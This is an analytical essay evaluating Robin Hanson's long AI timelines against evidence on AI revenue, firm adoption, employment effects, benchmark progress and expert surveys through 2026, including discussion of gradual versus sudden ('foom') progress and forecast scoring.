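That milestone is sensible but would come very late. OpenAI and Anthropic now have revenue equal to about 0.1% of the world's income. If AI has to earn about 30% to match human workers, that share would have to double a little over eight times. This would take until the mid-2030s if it doubles every year, and more than a century if it doubles every fifteen years. On the fast path, AI would still earn less than 4% of the world's income three years before it matched human workers, so someone who waited for its share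 to look large would have very little time to prepare.

ChatGPT doesn't seem to have changed Hanson's mind much. In *AI Risk Again* (3 March 2023), he still expected the shift to an AI-dominated economy sometime in the next few centuries, and wrote that people who raised similar alarms in the past had been "very wrong". Six weeks later, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he granted that the best systems now seemed to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. But he called AIs "still quite weak" and said they had a long way to go before they would have a big economic impact.

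Hanson took the danger to jobs seriously. In Quillette he wrote that a fairly sudden transition to an AI economy was perhaps not the most likely outcome, but likely enough to be worth considering. He warned that most people own little besides their ability to work, so they might starve after such a transition if they had no charity or insurance.

*Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* sets out his remedy. A financial firm would split a broad fund of shares, bonds and property into two assets. One would pay out only if machines suddenly took most jobs, which he defined as labour force participation falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. The other would pay out only if that didn't happen by a certain date. Workers would buy the first and investors the second. The price of the first would also serve as a forecast, since a price of $3 for each $100 of the fund would imply a risk of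 about 3%. He estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year.

The insurance is a clever plan for a complete collapse in employment, and the premium is low enough for many people to afford. It would pay nothing to a translator who lost her job while most people kept theirs, or to anyone if the same collapse took fifteen years. Hanson wrote that he had never persuaded anyone who worries about AI to set it up, and that he was "pretty sure" most investors thought the risk remote.

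The episode notes for his interview on The Cognitive Revolution list similar points: that computing power grows exponentially while automation grows steadily, and that chess and routine benchmarks are poor guides to AI's performance in the economy. The second point has held up well so far.

### Could a shrinking population stop progress first?

In August 2023 Hanson gave another reason to expect a long wait. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he argued that a typical year brings roughly the same number of innovations, each of which makes a small part of the economy a little more valuable. An economy that shrinks to half its peak size will find at most half as many each year. So if falling birth rates shrink the population and the economy, he wrote, innovation "grinds to a halt".

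He developed the idea in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, where he thought the world's population might peak in about thirty years. He thought innovation might then stop for many centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrived in time to make up for the lost workers. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he called a decline of several centuries, starting in about forty years, his new "default vision" of the future, and described human-level AI before then as an off chance.

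We can use his rule to calculate how much progress would be left. If the economy shrinks by a fraction d each year after its peak, and innovation shrinks in proportion, total innovation after the peak equals 1/d years of innovation at the peak's pace. The table adds the thirty years before the peak to that total.

| Economy shrinks each year by | Innovation after the peak, in years at today's pace | Total from now |
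|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 130 |
| 2% | 50 | 80 |
| 3% | 33 | 63 |

These totals may explain an odd item in the notes for The Cognitive Revolution. The item, "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years", comes just after one on a pause of several centuries. Hanson was probably asking whether 60–90 years of progress would be enough to reach full human-level AI.

At the pace most experts in Hanson's poll reported, eighty years would cover only 20% of the distance to human-level AI. If that pace grew by 5% a year, sixty years would be enough. The population argument is therefore not an independent reason to expect human-level AI to be far off, because it makes a long wait much longer but hardly matters if AI is a few decades away.

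An economy can also grow while its population falls, for example if the number of workers drops by 1% a year and each produces 2% more. Japan's population has been falling for more than fifteen years without its economy collapsing, though Hanson could fairly reply that Japan uses innovations from the rest of the world. His timing is on the early side, since the United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak in the 2080s.

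AI research is also a very small part of the economy, so it could keep growing for decades while the economy as a whole shrank. AI doesn't need to reach human level to help with research. If it let each scientist do twice as much, half as many scientists could keep up the old pace.

### Good at tests, clumsy at work

AI's abilities have grown much faster than Hanson expected, for example in language and analogy. His forecasts of how much of that ability would be useful at work have been more accurate.

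Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives a good example of the difference. OpenAI built GDPval, a test of realistic tasks from many occupations, with the help of hundreds of experts. GPT-5.2 soon matched the experts, but the effects on the economy remained small. An Epoch AI researcher then tried the best available systems on three tasks from the organisation's work and guessed when they would succeed.

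| Task | What happened in early 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | It worked, but many results were wrong and features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but easier to rewrite than to correct | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article onto two websites | One system copied the main text onto one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

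The last task is the easiest for a person, taking about two hours of copying and formatting. One system tried to do it by scrolling down the page and reading one screenshot at a time.

Epoch AI cites a finding that may explain this. METR, a group that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, found that a system that can usually handle a five-hour software task may manage only about three minutes of work that requires looking at a screen and clicking. Both limits seem to double about twice a year. At that rate, the limit for screen work could rise from three minutes to two hours, a little over five doublings, by around late 2028. These are one person's experiments and guesses, and developers have released much stronger models since.

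Even if AI could do all three tasks, it wouldn't eliminate the researcher's job. The staff also prepare questions for podcast interviews, and if an AI wrote better ones, they would spend more time listening to the answers and asking good follow-ups. So a list of tasks that AI can do tends to exaggerate how close AI is to replacing anyone, and nobody knows how many other tasks remain for people until AI has taken over the easier ones.

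### How many firms use it?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share keeps rising at that rate, about six percentage points a year, half of firms will use AI by about 2031.

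The figure is hard to score because a firm counts as a user whether it has automated its whole billing department or asks a chatbot to write one advertisement. It also gives a plumber with two employees the same weight as a bank. Large companies seem to be moving faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so its clients and contacts may be keener on AI than most companies.

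The evidence on adoption is mixed, and Hanson gave no figure for it, so it's hard to say whether he was right. Nearly four in five firms still don't use AI almost four years after ChatGPT's release, which fits his view that new tools spread slowly. But adoption rose by more than a fifth in eight months, which isn't slow, and it rose even faster among large companies.

Office politics may be one obstacle to automation. A reader of *No Recent Automation Revolution* commented that he had spent years automating the work of air traffic controllers, inspection mechanics and others. He said that people who felt threatened had stopped every project that might have automated part of someone's job. This is only one man's account, but better software wouldn't have done much to overcome the resistance he described.

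### What has it done to output and jobs?

AI should have had its largest effect on programming by now, since that is the work the models do best. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

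A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose writing code is a third of the work of producing a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes

2/3 + (1/3)/2.8 = 0.79

of the original time, and a team can produce 27% more releases. Even if the coding took no time at all, it could produce only 50% more. The missing downloads suggest a further limit, which is that people don't need that many more programs.

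AI's effect on profits isn't yet spreading to more companies. McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%, even though many more large companies were scaling up agents. The companies that report an effect could be gaining more than before. Competition may also lead companies to pass some of the benefit on to customers, in which case profits would understate it.

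The best evidence that AI has affected jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young …* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. We would expect this if AI can do a junior programmer's routine work but not yet a senior programmer's.

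AI may not have caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back just as ChatGPT appeared. When a company stops hiring for any reason, it hurts young people first. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at exposed jobs in industries that never had a hiring boom, and by checking whether the gap keeps growing once interest rates have fallen. If the gap closes when hiring recovers, AI probably wasn't the main cause.

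Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall, it would amount to only about 0.3% of all employment, assuming that people aged 22–25 make up very roughly 8% of American workers and that a fifth of them are in the most exposed jobs. Hanson's preferred measure would probably not show this at all, because it tracks the average worker in each occupation and so combines junior programmers with senior ones.

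Hanson has been right so far about output and employment. His threshold for an unusual change was the loss of another ten jobs as big as driving within a few decades, and nothing close to that has happened. He deserves more credit for this than for most of his forecasts about AI, because many people expected mass unemployment soon after machines could write and reason this well.

### Is the gap closing?

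Since 2022, the gap between what AI can do and its effect on the economy has probably widened. Models went from writing passable paragraphs to matching experts on tests of professional work, but most firms still don't use them, and the share of firms reporting any effect on profits has stopped rising. The figures for large companies and young workers are the main signs that the gap may be starting to close.

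Whether it closes soon depends partly on why it exists. The Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* describes an "alarmed" camp, which expects continued jumps in AI's usefulness and fairly smooth adoption, and a "patient" camp, which expects unreliable systems and the difficulty of reorganising companies to slow adoption. Hanson clearly belongs with the patient camp. If the main obstacle is unreliability, further automation has to wait for better systems. But if companies are merely slow to reorganise, a lot of automation is already possible, and it could arrive quickly once a few firms show their competitors how to do it.

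The programming example shows why slow output growth now is a poor guide to later growth. Coding is a third of the work, so while AI speeds up only coding, a team can never produce more than 50% more releases. If AI also made the other two thirds 2.8 times as fast, the team could produce 180% more. Most of the gain would come at the end, when AI could do the work that had been limiting output.

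## How do defenders explain the misses, and do the explanations hold?

Hanson was right about jobs, but he lost his bet on GPT revenue. Most of the fields in his poll have also advanced much faster than the experts' answers implied. Several general defences might excuse these misses, and Hanson has made some of them himself.

### Is it too early to judge?

By 2026, only the arrival of human-level AI could have disproved the claim that it is at least a century away. Even the critic who went through the answers to Hanson's poll agreed that nobody can yet settle whether emulations or other AI will come first, though he thought the answer was already clear.

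We can still compare Hanson's dates with other people's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

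| Who and when | What has to exist | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2012 | Human-level AI, at current rates of progress | Probably after 2112 |
| Hanson, around 2022 | Computers smarter than people, apparently including emulations | About 2150 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that can do every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that can do every occupation | 2116 |
| Experts, 2026 | AI that meets the institute's definition | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
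| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI that passes a set of tests | October 2032 |

Metaculus forecasters give the earliest date partly because their tests are easier. As Scott Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly*, the AI has to answer expert questions, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set and pass a Turing test, which is much less than doing everyone's job.

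If human-level AI arrives before 2100, the 2026 experts also gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying their estimates by the 80% chance they gave for arrival before 2100 yields roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The remaining 20% covers everything after 2100, including never, so Hanson's estimate of a century is now a minority view. His weaker claim, that he was "pretty sure" human-level AI wouldn't arrive within thirty years, is much closer to the view of the experts, who would give it about a 60% chance of being right.

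Hanson could reply that people shouldn't trust the dates experts give when asked directly. He has a point, since the researchers' date for automating every occupation is later than 2112. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. A long wait is still possible, but it's much harder to defend a century as the minimum.

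Hanson also based practical advice on his forecast. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was too early to build a field of AI safety research, which he compared to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He thought a dozen people could usefully keep checking whether the time had come. This advice was sensible if human-level AI was two centuries away. If the experts' median is right, it was about thirty years away, which isn't long to train researchers and have them work on a hard problem. People had to decide whether to follow his advice long before 2112, when they could find out if it was good.

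### Does "current rates of progress" excuse him?

Hanson's century estimate assumed that AI would keep progressing at its current rate. The estimate may be correct under that assumption, but a forecast like this is useful only if the rate is likely to last, or if somebody also estimates how it will change.

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that past experience would remain a good guide only if the kinds of problems researchers work on, their tools, the people and their incentives stayed similar. At least two of these have changed a lot. Researchers now work with large general models, and the incentives are much larger. Epoch AI found that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, to $30.4 billion.

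Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the length of software task AI can complete doubled about every 196 days over the period since 2019 as a whole, but every 89 days from 2024. Later estimates put the recent doubling time nearer four months.

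So the condition has failed, but that excuses less than it seems to. Suppose a field had covered 5% of the distance to human level by 2012 and was advancing by 0.25 percentage points a year, as the typical answer in Hanson's poll implied. Even if its pace doubled in 2024, it would not reach human level until 2208. To get there by 2050, its pace would have had to increase about fourteenfold in 2024.

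Index points don't measure shares of the distance to human level, so a doubling in the index's pace may not mean that AI is approaching human level twice as fast. But if the experts' estimate of 2050 is roughly right, a doubling of pace can't explain most of Hanson's error. Either AI has accelerated far more than the index suggests, or the people in his poll greatly underestimated how far their fields had already come.

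In 2012 Hanson could say he was using one of the few measures of past progress available. Forecasters now have much better ones. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that a cautious person who distrusts speculation and wants clear empirical trends might have favoured long timelines five or ten years ago, but has less reason to now. This is a serious problem for Hanson because he recommends that kind of caution.

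### Is the economy the right yardstick?

Hanson has long distrusted impressive demonstrations, and prefers to look at what customers buy and which jobs disappear.

Hanson was using this standard before language models arrived. In 2014 he offered bets on labour's share of income and spending on hardware, in 2016 he wrote in an essay that a real transformation would bring huge new revenues, and in 2019 he recommended tracking the automation of American jobs. He deserves credit for choosing his measures early, and it would be unfair to accuse him of changing them afterwards.

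However, judging AI by how much money it makes doesn't excuse the century estimate. Hanson asked the experts he polled how close their fields had come to human ability, not how much money anyone made from them. A program that solves analogies as well as a person counts as progress on that question even if nobody buys it.

His economic measures also give conflicting results. Changes in employment have been small, as he expected, but revenue has grown faster than even enthusiasts predicted. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the true figure. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, which partly explains the error, but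 Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

Other economists share Hanson's view that impressive technology can take a long time to change the economy. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics told the writer Yascha Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI could suggest any number of cancer drugs, but each would still need years of clinical trials. He added that the amount of work for translators hadn't fallen, although many people had expected AI to destroy their profession.

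*AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of Charles Jones's (2026) article on AI and our economic future, uses a model with "weak links", the tasks that slow-moving people still have to do. These tasks hold back the economy much as planning and testing hold back programmers who use AI to write code. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones thinks weak links could delay faster growth for decades, but that growth might exceed 5% a year once machines had removed nearly all of them. After thirty years, average income would be about 1.8 times as high at 2% growth and 4.3 times as high at 5%. Jones finished the article before he began paid work at Anthropic in June 2026.

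This helps Hanson's forecast of slow automation, but not his view that AI is centuries from mattering much. Garicano expects AI to be about as big as the industrial revolution, and Jones thinks it will probably change the economy profoundly within decades. If they are right, we should see slow growth in the early years whether human-level AI is thirty years away or three hundred. In that case, employment, though a good measure of what AI has done so far, is a poor guide to how far it has to go.

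### Was he right that progress would be gradual?

Some would say Hanson got the more important question right, because no AI has suddenly taken over. He told AI Impacts that this question matters so much because people would have to solve a system's problems in advance if it could take over without warning. If AI develops gradually in many places, they can wait and fix problems as they appear. He was still sceptical of a sudden takeover, or "foom", in his 2023 Quillette essay, although it was the main fear of most of the Twitter followers who answered his poll about AI.

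Hanson's claim that AI progress isn't lumpy has done fairly well. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to its pace since 2024. Rivals have also stayed close. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the lead at 53 on 7 September 2026. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Xiaomi says its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone can download, scores 46.3.

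New methods also spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, for anyone to download in January 2025. Hanson would expect methods to spread this quickly, and it is hard to see how a firm could take over the world with a four-month lead unless progress became enormously faster.

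The survey that Epoch AI reviewed is another test of whether progress is smooth. If progress came mainly in big jumps, scores should be very hard to predict a year ahead.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Updated soon afterwards | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (experts score 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
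| Cybench: computer security | 35% | No update | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | No update | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were close, except on computer security, so progress seems to have been fairly predictable. But a single model, OpenAI's o3, had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, while the best score on RE-Bench hardly changed. A very hard test can produce such a jump even when ability improves steadily, because models fail almost every question until they are good enough to answer several.

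This weakens the evidence that both sides favour. A sudden jump on one test doesn't prove that the underlying progress was sudden. Smooth progress can also have sudden effects, which a commenter in Hanson's *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, apparently from March 2018, illustrated with the atomic bomb. Scientists made many small improvements that each added nothing to the explosion, and then the yield went from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT. Similarly, if most office jobs depend on the same few abilities, AI could become good enough for many of them at about the same time.

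Hanson wrote the post partly to say what would change his mind. He argued that one large advance, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, should change our view of overall AI progress no more than one big earthquake changes our view of earthquakes, but that two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed using citations as a test. In most fields, a few papers receive many of the citations, and the pattern is nearly the same across fields after adjusting for each field's average. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, he would expect its citations to be unusually concentrated, and he predicted that they weren't.

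Hanson deserves credit for naming a test, but it is a weak one. As he added a little later, citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on its size, in which case they wouldn't show how much bigger it was than other advances. Leading AI companies also now keep many details of their best models secret, so other researchers can't cite the unpublished methods.

The larger question is still open because AI has started to help build AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI doing very large software projects whose results are easy to check. Its author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expects it to be noticeably faster, partly because more useful AI speeds up AI research. If this effect becomes strong enough, a company's lead of a few months could matter much more than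 it has so far.

### Many separate tools, or a few general ones?

Hanson's other claim about intelligence has held up less well. He told AI Impacts that most of the value of tools in schools, companies and countries comes from many specific tools, and that intelligence is probably similar. He thought people imagine otherwise because they picture a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have been better at perhaps five deep things rather than 100,000 small ones.

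Since then, a few general models have replaced many specialised programs, most obviously in language processing. Garicano told Mounk that software companies' shares had fallen sharply because investors thought AI could replace many single-purpose products. Those investors may be wrong, but they are betting against the idea that most of the value lies in specific tools.

A defender could say that the specific tools still exist inside the model. Training may produce thousands of separate skills, each useful for only a few problems, like the brain modules Hanson described. That could well be true, and the uneven results on grid puzzles are consistent with it. But Hanson used the idea to argue that no single improvement could raise performance across most tasks. General training methods have done so repeatedly, so he was wrong about how people would have to build intelligence, even if he turns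 out to be right about how it is organised.

### Did history favour Yudkowsky?

In a late 2021 discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also expects fairly gradual progress, Yudkowsky claimed that events had supported his views better than Hanson's. His main evidence was that people who expected gradual progress seemed surprised by AlphaGo and its successor, AlphaZero. He added that they can always find some measure afterwards that shows smooth progress, and presumably will be able to even when the world ends.

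Hanson quotes an earlier version of the argument. AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people had learned about Go and played better as a result, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it improved extremely quickly without having to redesign itself. The AlphaGo Zero result was good evidence against Hanson's view that machines would have to duplicate a great deal of accumulated human knowledge. That evidence became weaker once language models, which learn from human writing, turned out to be far more useful than Go programs.

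Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how powerful general methods would be and how soon AI would matter. But he expected one system to leave the others far behind, and that hasn't happened. Christiano offered to bet him on almost any measurable trend. Yudkowsky said he was willing in principle, but didn't see why he should already know where they disagreed about the next few years. It is hard to credit him with winning on events if he can't say beforehand which events would count.

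A writer on LessWrong took up this complaint and warned against boasting about forecasting records that don't exist. He argued that claims like Yudkowsky's are too flexible to score, because nobody specified in advance what the events would prove. He wanted proper scores for stated probabilities. A reader objected that he had happily shared an essay calling Yudkowsky's record bad, although its evidence was just as informal. The writer replied that pointing out mistakes in unscored claims was reasonable when somebody used them to boast, and that bets were less informative than a long series of scored forecasts but better than nothing.

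By that standard Hanson is easier to judge than Yudkowsky, since he has made several bets and some have come due. The log score, a common way to score forecasts, is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and everyone else gets a negative number.

If foom never happens, Hanson's 1% forecast scores about 0.1 better than the 10% he attributed to Yudkowsky. But he lost his bet on GPT revenue. If he was 80% sure of winning it, he scores about 0.9 worse on it than forecasters who gave even odds, and that loss would be nearly ten times as large as his gain on foom. If he was only 60% sure, the loss would still be more than twice as large as the gain.

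The absence of foom therefore provides little evidence of Hanson's skill as a forecaster. Foom would still matter far more to everyone than the revenue bet if it happened.

### Didn't everyone get it wrong?

Most people used to dismiss language models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, which attributes the repeated underestimates to "exponential blindness", the difficulty of seeing where rapid growth leads. Experienced programmers have misjudged AI too. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that it would take a decade to make AI agents work. Two months later, according to Wiblin, Karpathy tried some new agents and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

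The researcher surveys are a better comparison because they name specific milestones. Alexander checked the 2016 forecasts of 352 researchers and found that they had done remarkably well up to early 2023. Their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. They correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

When Katja Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the researchers forecast badly. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected, and they had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened before the survey. ChatGPT reached five others about three months after it, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

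Alexander suggests that researchers habitually say fairly hard problems are about six years away, whatever the year. In the six years between the two surveys, the median forecast slipped by three years. If he is right, luck may explain much of the success of the 2016 forecasts, because such problems really were about six years from a solution then. But those forecasts were still a far better guide than Hanson's prediction that year that the boom would soon bust.

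This comparison is particularly damaging because Hanson claimed that his method was more reliable than asking researchers for dates. In 2022, researchers gave dates that were too late, but they still put most milestones within about ten years. Hanson's method was much further off, since even an answer of 20%, the most optimistic in his poll for any unsolved field, put human-level language ability eighty years away.

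Some people also did well, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who discusses his 2021 forecast in Asterisk's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He reasoned that developers would turn programs that predict text into chatbots, then have them write a lot more text to work towards better answers. He also expected developers to organise models into "bureaucracies" that would run for longer before they answered. This describes reasoning models and agents well. One success doesn't prove skill, because with enough forecasters somebody will always look prescient. Still, it was possible in 2021 to reason from existing methods to something close to what happened.

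Hanson can fairly say that AI keeps surprising other forecasters too, and even good ones may still underestimate how fast it is improving. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5, but a new measurement of 3.1 hours came out before the survey closed.

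Many of the others have changed their minds, though. The same panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. In about nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.5 to 7.9 and the experts' from 7.9 to 8.1. Both changes are small but in the direction the evidence suggests.

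### What has Hanson conceded?

Hanson's concessions have mostly been about particular achievements. In 2019 he admitted to AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a larger jump than perfectly smooth progress would produce, but said it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He also said foom had never been a "zero probability" scenario. By April 2023 he had accepted that the best systems seemed to pass the Turing test. He had already agreed, in his post on lumpiness, that change would be rapid once AI could replace most workers, but that had been his view for many years.

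His timeline has instead grown longer. Between 2008 and about 2022, his median date slipped from no later than 2108 to roughly 2150. It slipped by at least three years for every year that passed, about six times as fast as the researchers' milestones slipped between 2016 and 2022. His later argument about shrinking populations made him even more pessimistic.

He has some reason to be stubborn, since the job ratings he suggested watching showed no unusual change. But his own most direct test was what customers pay for systems like GPT-3, and by that test he should have shortened his estimate at least a little. As of late 2026, he doesn't seem to have done so.
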